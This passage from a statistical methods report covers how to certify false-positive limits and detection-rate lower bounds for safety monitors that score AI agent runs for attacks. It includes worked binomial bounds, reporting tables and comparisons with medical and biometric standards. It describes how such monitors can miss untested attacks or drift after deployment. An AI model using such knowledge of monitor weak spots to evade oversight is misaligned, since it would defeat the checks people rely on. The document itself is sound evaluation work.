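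Their theory covers error rates at a fixed threshold, as in claim A. For the FRR at a fixed FAR, the counterpart of claim B, they find the thresholds at the two ends of an interval for the FAR, compute an FRR interval at each, and report the full range the two intervals span. This method is close to the bracketing interval derived earlier and was similarly conservative, with coverage above the stated level at every FAR they tried on the photographs. They recommend adjusting the confidence level of the FAR interval to the sample, because a poor choice can make coverage much too high or too low. As an alternative, they bootstrap the ROC curve, which worked better at low FRRs after they smoothed the curve by assuming log-normal scores.

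### False alarms over a whole task

A monitor that scores every step of a task has several chances to raise a false alarm. If each of k steps has a false-alarm probability of p and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Steps in the task | 5% per step | 1% per step | 0.1% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
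| 10 | 40.1% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 18.2% | 2.0% |

Gao also gives bounds that hold under any dependence between steps. The probability of at least one alarm during a task is at least p, when all k steps raise alarms together, and at most kp (capped at 100%), when no two steps do. For ten steps at 5% each, the range is 5% to 50%. Testing more steps would estimate p more precisely but wouldn't narrow this range, because p doesn't determine how alarms cluster within tasks.

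When scores are positively correlated, the chance of at least one false alarm rises more slowly with the number of steps, but the sample is also less informative. In the normal model with a score correlation of 0.5, ten steps with a 1% false alarm rate each have a 6.7% chance of producing at least one, compared with 9.6% if the steps are independent.

Detections also accumulate when each case has several chances to be flagged. Ying and colleagues note that counting an infant as positive if either eye tests positive gives higher sensitivity and lower specificity than counting single eyes. The number of chances per case is also one reason Gao's results changed so much with the number of attempts.

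### Why a certified threshold needs independent tasks

The rule for certifying a threshold relies on the number of benign runs above t(α) being binomial, which requires the runs to be independent, not just exchangeable. With 400 benign runs, ten from each of 40 tasks, and the threshold at the largest score, the true FPR would exceed 1% with probability 0.99^400, or 1.8%, if the runs were independent. If all ten runs of a task always got the same score, there would be only 40 independent observations, and the probability would be 0.99^40, or 67%. In the normal model with a score correlation of 0.5, the probability is about 6%, which is above the 5% that the certificate allows.

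Applying the rule to each task's highest benign score, as Gao did in AgentDojo, avoids this problem. The tasks must still be independent of one another, but the runs within a task can depend on each other in any way. The certified limit then applies to the chance of at least one false alarm in a task with the same number of runs. Forty tasks can certify a limit no lower than 7.2% at 95% confidence, and a 1% limit takes 299 tasks. If the deployed agent will attempt each task only once, the developer would do better to use the 400 runs on 400 different tasks. The largest score would then certify an FPR of at most 0.75%.

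## Reporting practice: how a safety claim should state the combined error

Common statistics programs calculate confidence intervals for a detection rate, but they don't all calculate them for the same claim. The output looks much the same whichever claim the interval is for.

### What the software calculates

Prism, a statistics program, lists every threshold that could divide the sample, with the sensitivity and specificity at each. According to its maker, GraphPad, each threshold lies midway between two neighbouring values in the combined list of patients and controls, and each rate has its own Clopper-Pearson interval. Prism doesn't correct for the number of thresholds, which could reach 539 in the running example. A developer who locked a threshold in advance can use the sensitivity interval in the matching row for claim A. If the developer instead picks the row with 99% specificity,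 its sensitivity interval is a plug-in interval for claim B, whose coverage is about 88% in this example.

Epitools, a free online calculator for veterinary tests, finds the cut-points that meet a range of targets and prints Wilson intervals beside them (Ausvet, *Calculate test Sensitivity and Specificity and ROC curves*). These intervals treat the cut-point as known, so they are also plug-in intervals.

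The pROC package has one function that gives intervals for both rates at a chosen threshold and another, ci.se, that gives an interval for sensitivity at a chosen specificity. By default, ci.se runs the two-sample percentile bootstrap described earlier with 2,000 repetitions, a method explained in the manual page for the reverse function, *Compute the confidence interval of specificities at given sensitivities*. The default specificities are ten percentage points apart, so a developer with a 1% FPR target has to request 99% explicitly. The resulting interval still has the bootstrap's weakness at very low FPRs.

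In the haemorrhage example from Robin and colleagues, the sensitivity interval was 26.0% to 54.0% at a cut-off of 4.5 and 32.8% to 68.8% at 90% specificity. The second interval is eight points wider, but threshold error may not explain all of the difference. The specificity interval at 4.5 is centred on about 94%, so this cut-off is probably stricter than the one that gives 90%. Robin and colleagues also chose 4.5 using the same patients, as the point farthest from the diagonal in the high-specificity region, so the first interval is not a clean example of a locked threshold.

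None of these functions chooses a threshold that certifies an FPR limit, as claim C requires, but the calculation takes two lines of R. The first, `qbeta(0.95, 2, 499)`, gives 0.95%, the 95% upper bound on the FPR when the threshold is the second-largest of 500 benign scores. The second, `qbeta(0.0106, 28, 13)`, gives 50.7%, the lower bound on the detection rate derived earlier for the joint claim, based on 28 detections in 40 attacks.

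### What reporting standards ask for

Standards bodies generally ask for some measure of precision. An explicit requirement to include threshold error is much harder to find.

The best-known checklist for medical tests is STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy). *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items. Researchers should define their cut-offs and say whether they fixed them in advance, explain the intended sample size, and give accuracy estimates with their precision, "such as 95% confidence intervals". The checklist leaves more detailed methods for measurement uncertainty to future extensions, so a study that reported only a plug-in interval could satisfy every item.

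Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016) explain each item in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*. They warn against picking the cut-off that performs best on the test sample, because this makes accuracy look too high. They don't discuss the error in a cut-off estimated from a limited number of healthy people, although it affects a study they quote. That study measured a risk model's sensitivity at the specificity that a stool test has at 50 ng/ml. This is a claim B comparison, and estimating the model's matching cut-off adds error.

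*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* keeps the wording of the items on cut-offs, sample size and precision. It adds one item on whether the data represent the intended population and another on how any external test data differ from the rest. In one completed copy, the researchers left the sample size row blank. Checklists seem to change practice slowly. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations in which reports improved by an average of 1.4 items after the first version of STARD.

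Biometric systems, such as fingerprint and face matchers, also make decisions by comparing a score with a threshold. The contents list of ISO/IEC 19795-1, an international standard for testing these systems (ISO/IEC, 2021), includes a clause on the uncertainty of estimates and an annex on test size, but no heading for error in an estimated threshold. The annex is "informative", meaning it offers guidance and sets no requirements.

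The German standards body DIN lists a "rule of 3" and a "rule of 30" among the annex's headings. The rule of 3, in its usual form, is the approximation behind the earlier figure of about 300 benign runs for a 1% limit. Under the rule of 30, a tester needs at least 30 errors to have 90% confidence that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. For a monitor with a 1% FPR, that means about 3,000 benign runs.

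Recent guidance on AI evaluation mostly concerns benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a guide to statistical models for benchmarks. NIST's *New Report* summarises the guide's main distinction, between accuracy on the benchmark's own questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The usual interval, based on a simple average over the questions, is valid for accuracy on the wider population but too wide for accuracy on the benchmark itself. NIST therefore advises evaluators to define the quantity they are estimating. A monitor's developer likewise has to decide whether a claim covers only eight attack templates or new templates as well. NIST's summary does not mention alarm thresholds.

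A companion draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, sets out voluntary practices for running benchmark evaluations and includes a part on analysing and reporting results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of governments that includes the US and UK, builds on that draft. It tells evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring before they start, but it does not cover the interpretation of results, red-team tests or evaluations of agents, all of which are involved in a monitor's detection rate.

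### What to put in the report

These standards leave the matter open, so a developer has to decide what to disclose. The table gives a complete set of entries for claim C in the running example. The result on fresh benign runs was invented for this table.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | C: FPR of at most 1% and a detection rate above a stated floor |
| Samples | n = 500 benign runs, m = 40 attack runs |
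| Independent unit | One run per benign task, one run per attack template |
| Locking | Developer fixed the threshold and monitor version before scoring any attack run |
| Alarm rule | Alarm only when the score strictly exceeds the threshold |
| Rank and FPR bound | Second-largest benign score; FPR at most 1% with 96.0% confidence |
| Fresh benign runs | 2 false alarms in 500 (95% interval 0.05% to 1.4%) |
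| Detection | 28 of 40 (70%); at least 50.7% with 98.9% confidence |
| Total error probability | 5%, with 4.0% allowed for the FPR and 1.1% for detection; split chosen before scoring the attacks |

The report has to name the independent unit because 500 benign runs from only 50 tasks would be too few to certify a 1% limit on false alarms, and a reader who sees only "n = 500" can't tell how many tasks the runs came from.

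The entry on locking should record what the developer had already seen when choosing the threshold. A saved, dated threshold file is better evidence than an assurance that nobody looked at the results. The possible bias depends on the sample size. In the depression-screening study described earlier, *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, the overstatement of sensitivity fell from 6.4 percentage points with 100 participants to 2.2 with 500 and 1.8 with 1,000.

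A report should give counts beside every percentage. Cohen and colleagues note that researchers quite often make mistakes in calculating sensitivity and specificity, and that a table of counts lets others check the results. The report should also give the threshold's rank, so that anyone who knows n can reproduce the FPR bound. Readers could easily mistake a sample FPR of 0.2% for an estimate of the true rate.

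Fresh benign runs test the assumptions behind the bound, so the developer should report them whatever the result. If the fresh runs come from the same population as the calibration sample, the example should produce two false alarms on average, and eight or more would occur about 2% of the time. A developer who raises the threshold in response to a bad result has used the fresh runs for calibration and needs new ones for the next check.

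When n is too small, the report should say "not certifiable" and give the reason. For example:

> Not certifiable: 200 independent benign runs cannot support a 1% FPR limit at 95% confidence. The lowest limit they can support is 1.5%.

The minimum of 299 runs for a 1% limit applies when the entire 5% error allowance goes to that limit. A joint claim must also reserve part of the allowance for the detection rate, and splitting it equally raises the minimum to 368 runs.

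### Three sentences for three claims

The table puts the usual sentence next to a correct one for each claim.

| Claim | Threshold | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Usual wording | Fifth-largest benign score | "The monitor detects 80% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate." |
| A | Fifth-largest | "At the threshold we locked before testing, the monitor caught 32 of 40 attack runs (80%), and with 95% confidence it catches at least 66.8% of attacks from the population we tested." |
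| B | Estimated from 500 benign runs | "At a true false-positive rate of exactly 1%, we estimate that the monitor catches 80% of attacks from the population we tested, with an approximate 95% interval of 62.5% to 92.5% that allows for error in the threshold." |
| C | Second-largest | "With 95% joint confidence, our locked threshold has a false-positive rate of at most 1% and catches at least 50.7% of attacks from the population we tested; it caught 28 of 40 (70%)." |

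The usual sentence is misleading because it pairs a measured detection rate with a false-alarm rate that the developer only aimed for and had a 44% chance of exceeding.

The sentence for claim B gives the percentile bootstrap interval, which is approximate because only about five benign runs are above the threshold. A careful developer would also report the bracketing interval of 43.6% to 96.5%.

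A developer who has fixed the threshold at the fifth-largest score but not yet scored the attacks can still plan a joint claim with a looser limit on false alarms. That threshold has a 2.8% chance of an FPR above 2%, so allowing about a 2.2% chance of error in the detection bound keeps the joint confidence at 95%. If the monitor then detects 32 of 40 attacks, the lower bound on its detection rate is about 64%, and the claim would be "at most 2% false positives and at least 64% detection". This may well be more useful than the claim with a 1% limit if the reviewers can handle twice as many false alarms.

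### How the bound enters a risk estimate

A risk estimate depends on how many attacks the monitor misses. If a system faces A attacks a year and the monitor detects a fraction D of them, the expected number of missed attacks is A(1 − D). For a given A, a lower bound on D therefore gives an upper bound on that number.

Suppose there are 10 attacks a year (A = 10). With claim C's threshold, the measured detection rate of 70% implies three missed attacks a year, and the lower bound of 50.7% implies up to 4.9. If a monitor catches all 40 test attacks, its measured rate implies no missed attacks, but 40 trials are too few to justify that conclusion. The 95% lower bound of 92.8% implies up to 0.72 missed attacks a year, or about one every 17 months.

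The bound suits a claim that the harm stays below some limit, but it is too pessimistic as an estimate of the average outcome. A Bayesian estimate lies between the bound and the observed miss rate of zero, and is a reasonable input for a calculation of expected harm. If the Jeffreys distribution from the earlier section describes the uncertainty about D, 40 detections in 40 attacks give an average miss rate of 0.5/41, or 1.2%, which implies 0.12 missed attacks a year.

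Risk models usually multiply several uncertain quantities, such as the number of attacks, the miss rate and the damage from each missed attack. Multiplying 95% bounds for these three guarantees only 85% confidence in the result, because any of the bounds could be wrong. The result is also usually far above the likely value, because it assumes all three quantities are at their limits together.

Alternatively, a developer can give each quantity a probability distribution and simulate the total. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this with a Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. It also estimates how much each risk factor contributes to the uncertainty in total risk. A developer could use the same kind of breakdown to see whether more attack runs would make the final estimate noticeably more precise.

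A confidence level also differs from a judgement about how likely something is. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) argues that frequency-based probabilities don't fully describe uncertainty from limited knowledge. It suggests that assessors give a range of probabilities, such as 25% to 50%, and describe the supporting evidence and its strength. For a monitor, most of this uncertainty is about whether future attacks will resemble the tested ones.

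The calculation can keep the judgement about future attacks separate from the sampling bound. Let w be the share of future attacks that come from the tested population. If nothing is known about detection of the others, the overall detection rate is at least w times the bound. With w = 75% and a bound of 50.7%, the overall rate is at least 38%. The test data support the 50.7%, but the developer has to defend the 75% on other grounds.

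### What no sampling interval covers

Detection rates depend on the mix of cases in the test. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, an exercise test for heart disease detected 39% of patients with one diseased vessel, 58% of those with two and 77% of those with three. Across the study's 169 such patients, the overall rate works out to about 58%, with a sampling interval of roughly 50% to 66%. A clinic whose patients all had one diseased vessel could expect about 39%, well outside that interval. Testing more patients in the original proportions would only have narrowed the interval around 58%.

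Attack samples have the same weakness. If the tested attacks are mostly blatant, the interval mainly describes detection of blatant attacks. Cohen and colleagues warn that studies comparing severe cases with healthy controls can overstate diagnostic accuracy. A developer who writes the attack runs by hand and takes the benign runs from ordinary use may create a similar contrast.

Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield recall in *A modern statistical and philosophical framework for uncertainty assessment* that biometrics researchers were asked in 1994 why performance in use differed from laboratory results, "often by orders of magnitude". ISO/IEC's biometric standard excludes error rates for people who deliberately try to subvert the system. A safety claim about a monitor can't exclude deliberate attacks, since they may be the main reason for having the monitor.

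Better statistics for the test data don't remove the problem. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) compares Miller's error bars with HiBayES, a Bayesian framework from the UK AI Security Institute that models groups of related tasks. Both methods implicitly assume that the test data represent how people will use the system, but neither explicitly models that use.

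Benign behaviour can also change after deployment, as it did between calibration and test in several of the evaluations described earlier. A developer can at least measure this change. When attacks are rare, nearly all alarms are false, so the share of deployed runs that raise an alarm is close to the current FPR. If 150 of 10,000 independent runs raise an alarm, the alarm rate is between about 1.3% and 1.8%, and a certified limit of 1% no longer holds.

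A developer can notice within days that the FPR has doubled, but a fall in the detection rate could go unnoticed until someone discovers the harm or runs another test, because a missed attack raises no alarm. The report should therefore give the date of the attack test, describe the types of attack it included, and name the changes that would require a new test, such as a new version of the monitor.

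### Whether lower bounds undersell good monitors

A monitor's lower bound can be low because the test was small or because the monitor is weak. A monitor that caught 300 of 400 attacks (75%) has a 95% lower bound of about 71%, while one that caught 32 of 40 (80%) has a bound of 66.8%. A buyer who ranked them by their bounds would choose the first, though the second may well be better. If attacks are expensive to produce, a developer could also test too few to show that a monitor meets a required detection rate, even when it exceeds that rate, and a company might then deploy no monitor at all.

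The simplest reply is to print both the measured rate and the lower bound. NIST's general guidance on measurement is to report an estimate with an evaluation of its uncertainty, and STARD's item on precision is effectively the same. The sentence for claim C above gives both numbers, 70% and 50.7%. Someone choosing between monitors can use the measured rates, preferably with an interval for the difference, and someone who needs a minimum can use the bound.

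A report that gives both the point estimate and the lower confidence bound still has to choose one for the headline, which people tend to repeat without the rest. For a safety claim, the lower bound is probably the better choice, because the harm from relying on a detection rate that is too high usually falls on people other than the developer. A developer who thinks the bound is unfairly low can raise it by testing more attacks.

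These bounds account only for sampling error. A change in the attacks or the benign runs can push the true rates past them, so it would be wrong to call them worst cases. They also depend on the confidence level the developer chooses. If a monitor catches 28 of 40 attacks at a locked threshold, the lower bound on its detection rate is 56% at 95% confidence and about 62% at 80% confidence. A developer can publish both, and a reader with less at stake can reasonably use the 80% bound.
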